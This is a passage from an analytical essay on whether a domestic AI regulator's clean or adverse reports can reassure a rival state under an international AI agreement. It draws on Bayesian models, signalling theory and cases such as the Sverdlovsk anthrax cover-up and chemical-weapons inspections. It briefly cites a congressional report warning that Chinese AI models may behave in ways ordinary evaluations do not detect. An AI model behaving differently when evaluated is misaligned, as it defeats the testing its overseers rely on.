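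The regulator also has to find the violation in time for the rival to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause in frontier development between a leading state and a follower six months behind. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. Two years into the pause it would need only 5.74 months, because its stock of compute would have kept growing. If inspectors kept working at the same rate, a 32 per cent chance of exposing the breach within 12 months would mean only about a 17 per cent chance within 5.74 months, so their work would reassure the rival less each year.

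### Cheap talk and biased messengers

A controlled regulator's clean report is what economists call cheap talk, a message that doesn't in itself leave the sender worse off. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a better-informed sender who uses such messages to influence a listener's decision. In the model, the messages are more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, talk can reveal everything the sender knows if the two sides want the same thing, but it conveys nothing useful if their interests are directly opposed.

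As the sceptics point out, a cheating government wants a clean report as much as a compliant one does. A report from a regulator the government controls therefore leaves the rival's belief at 0.30, even though both states may have an interest in preserving the agreement.

A message can carry more information if it is hard to fake. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI. The state knows whether it would abuse that advantage, but its rival does not. The state chooses a signal, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive conflict. Creating a powerful regulator could be a hard-to-fake signal if it would harm a government that planned to cheat much more than an honest one, for instance because exposure would ruin the cheating government's leaders at home.

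A regulator free from government control may still not be believed. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, studied mediators who warn one side in a dispute that the other will fight unless it gets a concession. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, correctly warned its generals that Britain would fight, but General Galtieri dismissed the warning. In 1999 Russian envoys warned Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, of a NATO ground attack, and he accepted NATO's terms.

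Kydd's explanation is that Russia sided with Serbia and would have told Milosevic if it had thought NATO was bluffing. Haig sympathized with Britain, so the Argentines had reason to discount what he told them. Even a neutral mediator who only wants peace has a reason to tell each side that the other will fight. Saying so makes a settlement more likely whether or not it is true, so neither side should believe it.

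A regulator whose staff care mainly about preserving an AI agreement would face a similar temptation. They might call a doubtful case clean to protect the agreement, even if no minister had asked them to. To a rival, *q* therefore has to mean willingness to expose a breach, and neutrality is a poor guide to that. A clean report would be more reassuring from an inspector who thought the agreement was a mistake and wanted a reason to end it, though that inspector's accusations would be less convincing. Kydd's model likewise has an upper limit on useful bias, beyond which a mediator would mislead even the side it favours.

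### An adverse report

Now let *f* be the chance that an independent regulator wrongly accuses a compliant state. A cheating state gets an adverse report with probability *qd*, and a compliant state gets one with probability *qf*. Since *q* multiplies both, it cancels out:

belief in cheating after an adverse report = vd / [vd + (1 − v)f]

With *d* at 0.8 and *f* at 0.05, an adverse report takes the rival from 0.30 to 0.87. It would do so even if the rival had previously thought there was only a 2 per cent chance that the regulator was independent, because in this model a controlled regulator would never have published the report. (Allowing for false alarms barely affects clean reports. The 0.13 in the table becomes 0.14.)

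Access still matters, because if *d* is only 0.1 and *f* stays at 0.05, an adverse report raises belief in cheating only to 0.46. Among 100 such states, independent regulators would catch 3 of the 30 that cheat and wrongly accuse 3 or 4 of the 70 that comply, so slightly more than half of the accusations would be mistaken.

Political scientists have made a similar argument about advisers. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers 1998) builds on a model by Randall Calvert in which leaders learn more from a biased source than from a neutral one when the biased source recommends something unexpected. Kydd points out that Calvert's advisers have fixed tendencies and do not choose strategically what to say. A government can act strategically, and it may sometimes want its regulator to publish an adverse report, for example to punish a company that displeased it or to blame a private laboratory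 for work the army ordered. In such cases *q* no longer cancels out, and the rival has to consider who gained from the accusation.

### Learning from a regulator's record

A rival will seldom see the regulator report a breach of the agreement itself, so it will more often have to estimate *q* from the regulator's past findings on other subjects.

Suppose the rival starts with a probability *q* of 0.2 that the regulator is independent, then learns that the regulator once published a finding that seriously harmed its government. An independent regulator would have published it with probability 0.5, say, and a controlled one with probability 0.05. Bayes' rule raises *q* to 0.71. If the regulator has good access (*d* of 0.8), its next clean report would then lower the rival's belief in cheating from 0.30 to 0.16. With *q* still at 0.2, the same report would have lowered that belief only to 0.26.

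A government that understands this can stage confessions by letting its regulator announce, for example, that a ministry filed its records late or that a laboratory failed to register a small group of chips. If a controlled regulator would publish such a finding with probability 0.4, the finding raises *q* only from 0.20 to 0.24, and the rival's belief in cheating is still 0.26 after the next clean report. Five such findings would raise *q* to 0.43, but only if the rival could treat each as separate evidence, and they might all be part of one plan.

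Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled relationships in which one party is unsure of the other's motives and can judge them only by the other's actions. A party becomes credible by consistently providing accurate information, and can sometimes gain by later exploiting that reputation. A government that expected to need one important lie could first allow years of accurate reports about small matters. Rivals should therefore give more weight to a regulator's past findings if they were more damaging to the government.

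### When to stay in the agreement

Let *p* be the rival's belief in cheating after it has considered all the evidence, and count the value of leaving the agreement as zero. If it stays, it gains *B* if the other state complies and loses *L* if the other state cheats. Staying is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL* on average, which is more than zero only when:

p < B / (B + L)

If the loss would be nine times the gain, the limit is 0.10. A rival that starts at 0.30 should leave, even after a clean report from the regulator with *q* and *d* of 0.8, which lowers its belief only to 0.13. An outside check with a 0.5 chance of detecting cheating, perhaps by satellites or foreign inspectors, would not be enough on its own either, since finding nothing would lower belief only to 0.18. The two checks together would be enough, because if both find nothing, belief falls to 0.07 and the rival should stay.

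The rival starts with odds of 30 to 70 that the state is cheating, and each clean result multiplies those odds by the chance that the check would have missed the cheating. That chance is 0.5 for the outside check, 0.36 for the regulator, and 0.18 for both together. The rival's belief falls below the limit only if the combined chance of a miss is below about 0.26. A regulator working alone would therefore need a *qd* above 0.74. With the outside check it would need only about 0.48, which is still a lot to ask. If the outside check were combined with the doubtful regulator from the table, with *q* of 0.2 and *d* of 0.5, the rival's belief would be 0.16, which is above the limit.

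Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, found that with limits like this, a small loss of independence can greatly reduce a report's influence. In their main example, a national leader wants a firm to invest and asks the central bank to report on the economy. The bank either follows its announced method or, if it gives in to pressure, publishes whatever the leader wants. The firm initially thinks the economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and it will invest heavily only if it is at least 75 per cent sure that the economy is good. If the bank has a two-thirds chance of resisting pressure and its method fully reveals the state of the economy, a good report makes the firm exactly 75 per cent sure. If the chance is any lower, no report can persuade the firm to invest heavily.

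The leader in this example can partly make up for the bank's weaker independence, but only by commissioning a report that reveals everything. She would have commissioned a vaguer report from a fully independent bank, one that sometimes made a bad economy look good, so the firm ends up better off with the less independent bank. By the same reasoning, a government whose regulator is under some suspicion has a motive to let it see and publish more. For example, if *q* fell from 0.9 to 0.8, a regulator working alone would need its *d* to rise from about 0.82 to 0.93 to keep the rival in the agreement.

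The limit of 0.10 depends on the assumed values of *L* and *B*, and some published models imply a very different limit. In Gan's illustrative example, each state gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race, while a state that keeps waiting as the other advances gets 0.6. Compared with both racing, staying in the pause therefore gains 1.5 if the other state also pauses and loses 0.4 if it advances, which puts the limit at about 0.79.

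In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assign each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back as long as it thinks the probability that its rival will race is below about 0.89. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still support cooperation.

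A rival with either set of payoffs would stay in the agreement at 0.30 without reading any report. Both models assume that a race would be very dangerous, through loss of control over AI and, in Katzke and Futerman's model, war between great powers, so racing is only slightly better than falling behind. A government that took those dangers less seriously, and feared above all that its rival would gain a decisive military lead, might well think that *L* was nine times *B* or more. Two governments could therefore agree about a regulator's honesty and still disagree about whether its report was good enough.

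### Shared blind spots and captured regulators

The 0.07 for two checks assumes that they fail independently. If the outside check can detect only violations that the regulator would also have exposed, it adds nothing, the rival's belief stays at 0.13, and the rival should leave. This could happen if both checks concentrated on large registered data centres while the state trained its model somewhere else. A rival gains more from checks with different weaknesses, such as satellites that can find an unregistered building and inspectors who can read the records inside a registered one.

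Repeated reports from one regulator share a weakness, because a government that controls the regulator this year will probably control it next year. If *q* is 0.2 and applies once to all of the regulator's reports, rather than separately to each, even an endless series of clean reports can't lower belief in cheating below 0.26. Repetition can make up for inspectors who sometimes miss cheating, but not for a regulator that would never report it.

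More seriously, *q* may depend on whether the state is cheating. A government that plans to break the agreement has a strong reason to capture its regulator first. Suppose that 95 per cent of compliant states have independent regulators, but only 45 per cent of cheating states do. If 30 per cent of states cheat, the overall average is still 80 per cent, and a rival that knew only this average would use a *q* of 0.8. It should use 0.45, because a clean report is reassuring only to the extent that a cheating state would have failed to get one.

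With a *q* of 0.45 and a *d* of 0.8, a clean report leaves belief in cheating at 0.22, compared with 0.13 using the average figure. Adding the outside check lowers belief to 0.12, which is no longer below the limit of 0.10. An adverse report also raises belief less, to 0.76 instead of 0.87, because *q* no longer cancels out.

Deterrence can produce the same pattern without any plot to capture the regulator. In Gan's example, a 32 per cent chance of timely exposure is enough to make a secret breach no more attractive than compliance. A government that knows its regulator would expose it may therefore decide not to cheat, and the governments that still cheat will mostly be those that control their regulators. The independent regulator then helps the rival by making cheating less likely, which lowers *v*. The rival would miss this benefit if it looked only at how far each clean report moved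 its belief.

The timing of a regulator's creation matters for the same reason. In an earlier version of their paper, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2019) let a sender design an institution before learning whether the news would be good or bad. If she is trying to win over a large public, she always chooses an institution that resists pressure when the news is bad. A government that had already decided to cheat would want one that gives in. Rivals should therefore give more credit to protections that a state adopted before it had anything to hide and cannot easily repeal. They should also lower *q* after a sudden change in a regulator's leadership or powers, even if its record was good until then.

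## The argument that a rival will discount any domestic body

In the probability model, a domestic regulator has some influence only if the rival thinks there is a real chance that the regulator is independent. Sceptics think no prudent government would accept that there is such a chance with a body inside a rival state when its own security is at stake. Their argument has three premises.

1. A rival cannot tell actual independence from staged independence.
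2. When the stakes are high, the executive can withhold access from a regulator, silence it or replace its leaders.
3. Being deceived would cost the rival too much for it to take the risk.

They conclude that only external or technical verification counts.

### The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak

The best evidence for the first premise comes from the Soviet Union. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak began in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals that was off limits to foreigners and contained a military biological facility called Compound 19. The outbreak killed at least 68 people, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), an introduction to declassified American documents on the case. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons but allows defensive research. The convention had no inspectors, and Wasil,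 Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, blame its failure to detect Soviet cheating partly on its reliance on self-reporting by states.

News of the outbreak reached the West that October through a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. American analysts reviewed satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat and told outsiders little else for several years.

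In 1986 Soviet officials gave a much fuller account to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-time supporter of the ban on germ weapons. Three Soviet health officials who had dealt with the outbreak presented it again in April 1988, at meetings Meselson arranged in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They said contaminated feed had infected livestock, and people had fallen ill after eating black-market meat. They described 79 cases and 64 deaths, none from inhaled anthrax, and showed autopsy data. Meselson called the explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

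Meselson had reasons for this view. The CIA had asked him to review its evidence, which consisted mostly of second-hand reports from Soviet doctors, and he found gaps in it. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual, and Soviet veterinarians had reported deaths among animals before doctors reported any among people. The US government had also accused Soviet allies of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, which later investigations failed to substantiate. Still, a cable from the US Embassy in Moscow records his view that the explanation his Soviet hosts gave was plausible but that its truthfulness was another question.

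The explanation was false. In February 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's new president, told President George Bush that an accident at a Soviet germ warfare installation had caused the outbreak. Meselson took a team to the city that June and went back in August 1993. Autopsy slides showed damage typical of inhaled anthrax. The team also mapped where the victims had been, and nearly all had been within a narrow plume downwind of Compound 19. People who had worked in the Soviet programme later explained that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

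Some local officials knew at the time that the meat story was wrong. One of them, Romanenko, recalled decades later that he and his colleagues "all understood that this was utter nonsense", according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*. They still spent months seizing and testing meat, and KGB agents took medical records from Romanenko's office. A foreign observer would have seen real health officials carrying out real inspections.

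This is strong evidence that experts under a government's control can convince a capable and fairly cautious outsider. But these experts did not convince the rival state. Two days after the Washington meeting, David Einsel, a major general and senior intelligence officer, sent the CIA's deputy director a secret memo titled *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (1988). He accepted that the account was plausible but said it did not fit the intelligence. He also found problems in the Soviet figures. Two-thirds of the victims were male, nearly all were adults, and no household had more than one case, which he thought looked much more like an accident at work than like families eating bad meat. The Soviet Union had also been reporting only about 17 cases of intestinal anthrax a year.

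The fuller Soviet account therefore gave the Americans more to check. A false report with case numbers, ages and dates is harder to write than one of two sentences, because the details must be consistent with each other and with whatever the rival already knows. This is a reason to pay more attention to a regulator's detailed findings than to a bare statement that it found no violation.

American intelligence was right about the main question but wrong about much else. A Defense Intelligence Agency pamphlet attached to Einsel's memo described a probable explosion, a release of up to 10 kilograms of dry spores and reports of a thousand or more cases. Because people kept dying for nearly two months, analysts also assumed that contaminated meat had caused the later deaths. Studies from the 1950s, which researchers rediscovered afterwards, indicated that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to produce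 symptoms. Meselson's team put the release at no more than about a gram. American weapons specialists scoffed at that figure and insisted that pounds of spores had been released.

A more basic objection to resting the first premise on Sverdlovsk is that the Soviet Health Ministry did not even appear independent. No court or opposition party could have defended its officials if they had contradicted the army, and every foreign government knew this. The case shows that a dictatorship can stage expertise. Faking a long public record of adverse reports and lost court cases would take much more work, and the Soviet episode doesn't show whether a government could do it.

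The rest of the Soviet programme is more troubling for defenders of domestic regulators. After the accident, Moscow built a new anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, with an estimated capacity of 300 tons of spores in 220 days. Yeltsin, who was the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him about the outbreak, though the Arkansas paper describes him as part of the cover-up. If Yeltsin was right, even the most powerful civilian in the region could not find out what the laboratory was doing, and a regulator with excellent legal protections would have had little chance of doing so.

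American satellites did not reveal the size of the programme either. Wampler and Blanton note that Washington's accusations in the 1980s, which some scientists thought extreme, turned out to be understated. Much of the correction came from Ken Alibek, a defector who had been a deputy director of the Soviet germ warfare organisation and knew much that technical instruments had missed.

### American biodefence and Russian accusations

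The United States has also asked others to take its word about germ research. On 4 September 2001, The New York Times reported three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomb, the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment, and the Defense Intelligence Agency was planning to produce a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax. Officials described the work as defensive, meant to show what an enemy could do. But government lawyers had disagreed over whether the Biological Weapons Convention allowed the bomb tests, and the United States had left the projects out of the declarations that the convention's members exchange each year.

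A reviewer who sincerely thought that building a model bomb was defensive research could have cleared these projects without lying, while a Russian reading the same treaty could reasonably have called building the bomb a violation. Rivals therefore have to worry about how a regulator interprets the rules as well as whether it is honest. The American and Chinese promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would be especially open to this problem, since Bessent has already described the promise in two different ways.

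Six weeks before the story appeared, the United States had rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the convention. Wasil and colleagues attribute this opposition to concern about proprietary information. Officials told the Times that keeping the biodefence projects secret was another significant reason.

The Pentagon and, later, the Department of Homeland Security had internal groups that reviewed biodefence projects for compliance with the treaty. The United States also began to publish its annual declarations and let foreign officials visit some of its laboratories. None of this ended Russian accusations. In 2018 Russia's defence ministry alleged that an American-funded public health laboratory in Tbilisi, Georgia, was a cover for weapons research. Georgia invited foreign experts to inspect it that November. Russia declined to take part, and the experts who did reported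 nothing that conflicted with the treaty. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia made similar claims about laboratories there. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that she knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation that November, but Russian officials kept making the accusation.

Sceptics can fairly say that American openness did little to persuade Russia, the government the United States most needed to convince. But this case is a poor test of independent regulators, because the compliance reviewers worked for the departments whose projects they cleared. A Russian analyst had every reason to discount them. The foreign experts who visited Tbilisi did not persuade Russia either. If Russia's continued accusations prove that domestic review is useless, they prove the same about international visits, which is a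 conclusion the sceptics do not want to draw. A government looking for reasons to justify a war would also probably repeat the charge whatever it privately thought.

### The president's power to refuse an inspection

For the second premise, there is already plenty of American evidence on silencing regulators (the reported order to CAISSI to stop publishing) and replacing their leaders (*Trump v. Slaughter*). The clearest evidence on access is in the US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention.

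The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectors at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" of any site, whether or not the suspected state has declared it. The suspected state has no right to refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

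In 1998 Congress passed a provision, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, under which the president "may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States" after determining only that the inspection may pose a threat to national security interests. The provision begins by mentioning the aim of eliminating chemical weapons, but it sets no standard of proof and gives judges and Congress no say in the decision.

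The president can also object to an individual inspector, and no court may review the objection. To carry out a challenge inspection without consent, the government must get a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. Congress later put a similar presidential check on one kind of environmental sampling by nuclear inspectors.

Before the exemption became law, Amy Smithson argued in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998) that it directly contradicted what the United States had promised on joining the treaty, and that other countries would copy it to keep out inspectors whom Washington wanted to send. Three years later, Jonathan Tucker reported in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that India and Russia had taken steps to duplicate the American exemptions, which included a ban on taking chemical samples out of the country for analysis and tight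 limits on which chemical plants had to accept routine inspections. Tucker wrote that even if no president ever used the power, a country such as Iran could claim the same right and Washington would be badly placed to object.

No president has had occasion to use it against a challenge inspection, because by July 2025 no member had requested one anywhere since the treaty came into force, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The damage so far has been to the treaty's rules and to American standing, and no one can say how a president would act if inspectors asked to see a sensitive site.

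Governments can also restrict access without formally refusing it. Tucker reported that during routine inspections of American chemical plants, US officials defined each site's boundary so narrowly that inspectors could not verify the absence of banned chemicals. The companies had generally been willing to compromise, but the government had not. A regulator could face the same obstacle at an AI laboratory if officials let it into the building but ruled that half the computers belonged to a different facility.

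All of this supports the premise, but it also creates a problem for the sceptics' conclusion, because the exemption also applies to international inspectors, whose work the sceptics think is the kind that matters. A president who can keep an American regulator out of a military laboratory can also keep out a Chinese or UN inspector, and would have more public support for doing so.

External inspectors still have one advantage over a domestic regulator, because they can tell the rival when someone refuses them access. A domestic regulator might stay silent about a refusal, either by choice or because its government ordered it to. The law setting up the regulator could narrow this gap by requiring it to publish every refusal, with the date and the name of the official responsible. The government could break that law too, but the regulator's reports would then have an obvious omission, and someone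 on its staff would know the reason.

An executive that uses these powers also tends to leave evidence, as the order to CAISSI did. The evidence is hard to interpret, since a government might keep inspectors out to protect an unrelated secret. But a rival that saw it could at least stop relying on the regulator, so trusting the regulator until then is less dangerous than the sceptics suggest.

### Suspicion in Washington and Beijing

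On the third premise, many Americans already think that trusting a Chinese promise on AI would be foolish. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that Beijing favours AI arms control partly because it "intends to cheat". They expect the United States to obey any agreement while the Chinese Communist Party ensures that China does not. They compare this to Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements.

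Their conclusion goes further than their direct evidence about China supports. That evidence mostly concerns trade agreements, which they accuse China of exploiting to gain access to foreign markets while using its national power to prevent enforcement against itself. A state that cheats on market access might still comply with an agreement whose collapse would endanger it.

In the same passage, Dodge and Hochberg concede that China understands American law generally enforces treaties at home, and so knows the United States will more or less comply. Anyone who accepts this must also accept that a rival can distinguish a state whose institutions constrain it from one whose institutions do not, which contradicts the first premise, at least for China's view of the United States. Chinese officials might not agree with the claim, and it is more convincing for American companies, which courts can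 punish, than for secret work by the American government.

Official statements in Washington show similar distrust. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The chairmen's foreword compares Chinese AI to the Chinese telecoms equipment, made by Huawei and ZTE, that spread through American networks before the government decided to pay for its removal. The report also warns that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. Since the committee doubts even American tests of these models, it is unlikely to be satisfied with a Chinese regulator's tests.

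China has been just as dismissive of American findings. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The next day Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called for an end to "unfounded accusations", according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said that Washington wanted to suppress competition. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports that the ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

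The two ministries defended China differently. Mao attributed Chinese advances to self-reliance, while the commerce ministry described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. The commerce ministry's defense comes closer to admitting the conduct but denying that it was wrong.

Beijing's reaction is weak evidence of how it would treat an independent regulator, because none of the agencies was one. The NSA is part of American military intelligence. China's defence ministry had reacted the same way a year earlier, when an anonymous American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping the Chinese military. A ministry spokesman called the claim "slander and smear" (Jiang, 2025, *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*).

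CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are a better test, since the centre is at least a technical body and publishes scores. Even so, its announcement about DeepSeek gave Chinese readers good reason to be suspicious. The centre found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. The statement from NIST, its parent institute, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calling the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". Lutnick also said that American AI "dominates". The measurements may have been sound, but when a minister presents a laboratory's results as a victory, foreigners have an easy reason to ignore them.

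On 23 July 2026 the centre and Britain's AI Security Institute released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. So the halt in publication that officials had reportedly ordered in June was not total, and the exception concerned a Chinese product. One test measured whether a model could turn a given software weakness into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models, which the assessment did not name.

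The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported this as a straightforward research result under the headline *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen 2026). That is some evidence that a technical finding from a rival's testing centre can get a fair hearing, perhaps more easily with a second country's name on it. It is weak evidence about Beijing, though, because a newspaper doesn't speak for the government. The finding was also a mild criticism, since weak cyberattack ability doesn't violate any agreement.

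A careful rival would discount a domestic regulator's clean reports because they serve the interests of the regulator's country, but would believe adverse reports that hurt those interests. Chinese editors sometimes treat American claims this way. In September 2026 the business news site Huxiu published a Chinese translation of a report on Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The editors' introduction called the report a product of confrontational thinking, denied that it represented objective facts and urged people to read it critically. But the headline, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), presented the report as a rare admission by American hawks that they were losing ground.

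### Public dismissal and private belief

Mao told reporters that she had not read the American reports whose accusations she was rejecting, so her answer cannot have rested on the evidence in them. A spokesperson's job is to state a position, and China would probably have taken this one even if its own analysts had believed every word of the advisory. Trump and Xi were also due to discuss AI governance within weeks, as The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* noted, and neither government would want to open such talks with an admission.

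Secret documents sometimes show what officials privately thought, though usually decades later. In the Sverdlovsk case, they show that American accusations broadly matched private belief. In October 1979 the CIA considered a germ warfare accident only one possible explanation and thought the evidence insufficient. By about 1980 it privately called the circumstantial evidence "compelling", and in a 1988 memo Einsel was as sceptical of the meat story as the government was in public. No comparable files are open on what Russian officials believe about the laboratories in Georgia and Ukraine, or on what Chinese officials believe about CAISSI.

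Until such files appear, a government's actions are a better guide than its public statements, but even actions can mislead. Tucker points out that the United States publicly accused Iran of continuing to make chemical weapons but never requested a challenge inspection there. He suggests that it may have wanted to protect its intelligence sources, or feared that Iran would demand an inspection in return, so the lack of a request need not mean that Washington disbelieved its own accusation.

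Under an AI agreement, the best evidence of whether a government trusts its rival's compliance would be actions that require a real sacrifice. A government that called a foreign regulator's reports worthless, but kept its own training runs within the agreed limit year after year, would be acting as if something had reassured it. That reassurance might come partly from the regulator or entirely from satellites. A government that praised the regulator while secretly preparing to resume large training runs would be acting as if it had not been reassured.

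Public dismissal can do damage even when it is insincere. A president who has called the other side's regulator a puppet for years will find it hard to cite its reports when the legislature asks why the country should stay in the agreement. The sceptics' prediction could come true even if their reasoning is wrong, because governments that expect to need the accusation later will avoid giving the regulator any credit now.

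### How much the premises prove

If all three premises are true, they make a strong case that a clean report from a domestic regulator is insufficient. In the model, the first two limit the chance that the regulator is independent and would find a violation, and the third lowers the level of suspicion at which a rival should leave the agreement.

This argument does not show that a clean report is worthless, because being unable to tell whether a regulator is independent is different from knowing that it is controlled. If a rival thinks that half of all cheating states have independent regulators, cannot tell which kind it faces, and gives an independent regulator an even chance of finding the violation, a clean report should lower its estimated probability of cheating from 0.30 to about 0.24. That change is too small to keep a frightened government in an agreement, but the sceptics' conclusion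 requires that the report make no difference at all.

The sceptics can conclude that a domestic regulator's assurances are worthless as evidence if they add a stronger claim, that any government determined to cheat will first bring its regulator under control. For some states this is close to the truth. No Soviet health official in 1979 was going to publish a finding that the army had broken a treaty, so Washington could learn nothing from the absence of such a finding. Whether the claim holds for a country with courts, elections and a hostile press depends on facts about that country that cannot be deduced from the three premises.

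The word "only" in the conclusion is also hard to defend, because external verification has the same weaknesses to a lesser degree. A president can refuse inspectors, and intelligence agencies can be wrong, as they were about yellow rain, or miss an entire factory. Dodge and Hochberg reason the same way and conclude that meaningful verification against an adversary is almost impossible, above all for AI, where the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote that part of the article.) Their position is consistent, but a sceptic who wants to keep external inspections has to accept that imperfect evidence can be worth having, and then has no principled reason to give a domestic regulator's evidence no weight.

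The two kinds of evidence are often hard to separate. Meselson's team was foreign, but it solved the Sverdlovsk case with autopsy slides, interviews and records from the city itself. That material had existed since 1979, but for 13 years outsiders had no permission to examine it.

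## The argument that visible independence earns trust abroad

Defenders of domestic regulators can concede the Soviet case and still argue that some other states work differently, and that foreigners can see the difference. They point to voters who punish leaders for breaking their word, independent bodies that take decisions out of a government's hands, and the many people in an open society who could expose a secret. Scholars developed most of these ideas to explain threats of war and promises of low inflation, so the ideas need some adjustment to apply to promises about AI.

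### Voters and opposition parties

The theory of audience costs comes from Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), which models a crisis between two states as a contest of endurance. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate. An audience cost is the penalty a leader suffers, especially at home, for making a public threat and then backing down, and it rises as the confrontation goes on. A leader who keeps escalating takes a risk that a bluffer would rather avoid, so the opponent learns who means to fight. Fearon expected democracies to signal their intentions best, because their voters can remove a leader who backs down.

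In a 1998 article, *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises*, Kenneth Schultz added an opposition party to the account of crisis signaling. The opposition wants to win office, so it gains by attacking a bluff and has little reason to endorse a threat it expects to fail. If it publicly backs the government, the foreign target has a second source with different interests. Potter and Baum analysed 35 years of military disputes and found that an opposition isn't enough by itself, because voters also need widespread media to learn about a leader's blunders.

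A president who promised to limit training runs and then secretly broke the promise would give the opposition grounds for attack. A rival state could infer that the president would rather comply, and so be less suspicious even before reading a regulator's report. But voters can punish only the breaches they learn about. The expected audience cost of a secret breach is the political damage from exposure multiplied by the chance of exposure, so audience costs can't replace a regulator that might discover the breach.

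Later research has cast doubt on the theory even for threats made in public. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) reviewed crises since 1945 and closely studied those most likely to support the theory, such as those with a clear ultimatum and a show of force. They found almost no evidence that audience costs had mattered. Leaders avoided threats that would limit their options, and the public cared much more about whether a policy was sensible than about whether it matched the leader's earlier words. No dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. In the Suez crisis of 1956, which they consider the clearest ultimatum, the threatening government backed down and its public did not punish it.

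Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser reached a similar conclusion with statistics in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012). Several earlier studies had found that democracies' threats were more effective, but those studies used databases that included many disputes in which nobody had made a relevant threat. When Downes and Sechser counted only real demands backed by threats of force, democracies were no more successful than other states.

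Survey experiments give Fearon more support. When Michael Tomz asked people about imaginary leaders who made threats and didn't follow through, respondents disapproved, often citing inconsistency or incompetence. Snyder and Borghard object that a survey draws people's attention to the broken threat in a way that news coverage may not. They also cite an experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in which disapproval fell dramatically when the president could justify the change of course with new information.

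All this work concerns threats, and Snyder and Borghard explicitly leave promises aside. A written limit on training runs might bind a leader more tightly than a vague warning of "grave consequences". Even so, their finding about substance is worrying for an AI agreement, because a public that badly wanted its country to lead in AI might forgive a president who cheated to keep the lead, particularly one who could cite intelligence that the other side had cheated first.

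Psychologists and scholars of diplomacy have found that people tend to see an opponent as more united than it is, and to explain its conduct by its character instead of the pressures on it. This counts against the whole defence of domestic regulators, because an official in Beijing or Washington who thinks this way will assume a quarrel between a foreign regulator and its ministers is staged, or will miss it.

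### Giving up the power to break a promise

A government can also make a promise more believable by handing the relevant decisions to someone else. Economists developed this argument for inflation. A finance minister may sincerely promise stable prices and still be tempted to cut interest rates before an election. Investors and unions expect this, so they raise prices and wages in advance. The minister's temptation matters less if a central bank with protected governors sets the rate.

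The political scientist Giandomenico Majone applied the same reasoning to regulators, notably in *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001). A regulator who did whatever politicians wanted at the time would have the same credibility problem they do. Politicians who want people to believe a long-term commitment therefore need a delegate who is free to disagree with them, and it helps if the delegate cares more about the commitment than they do.

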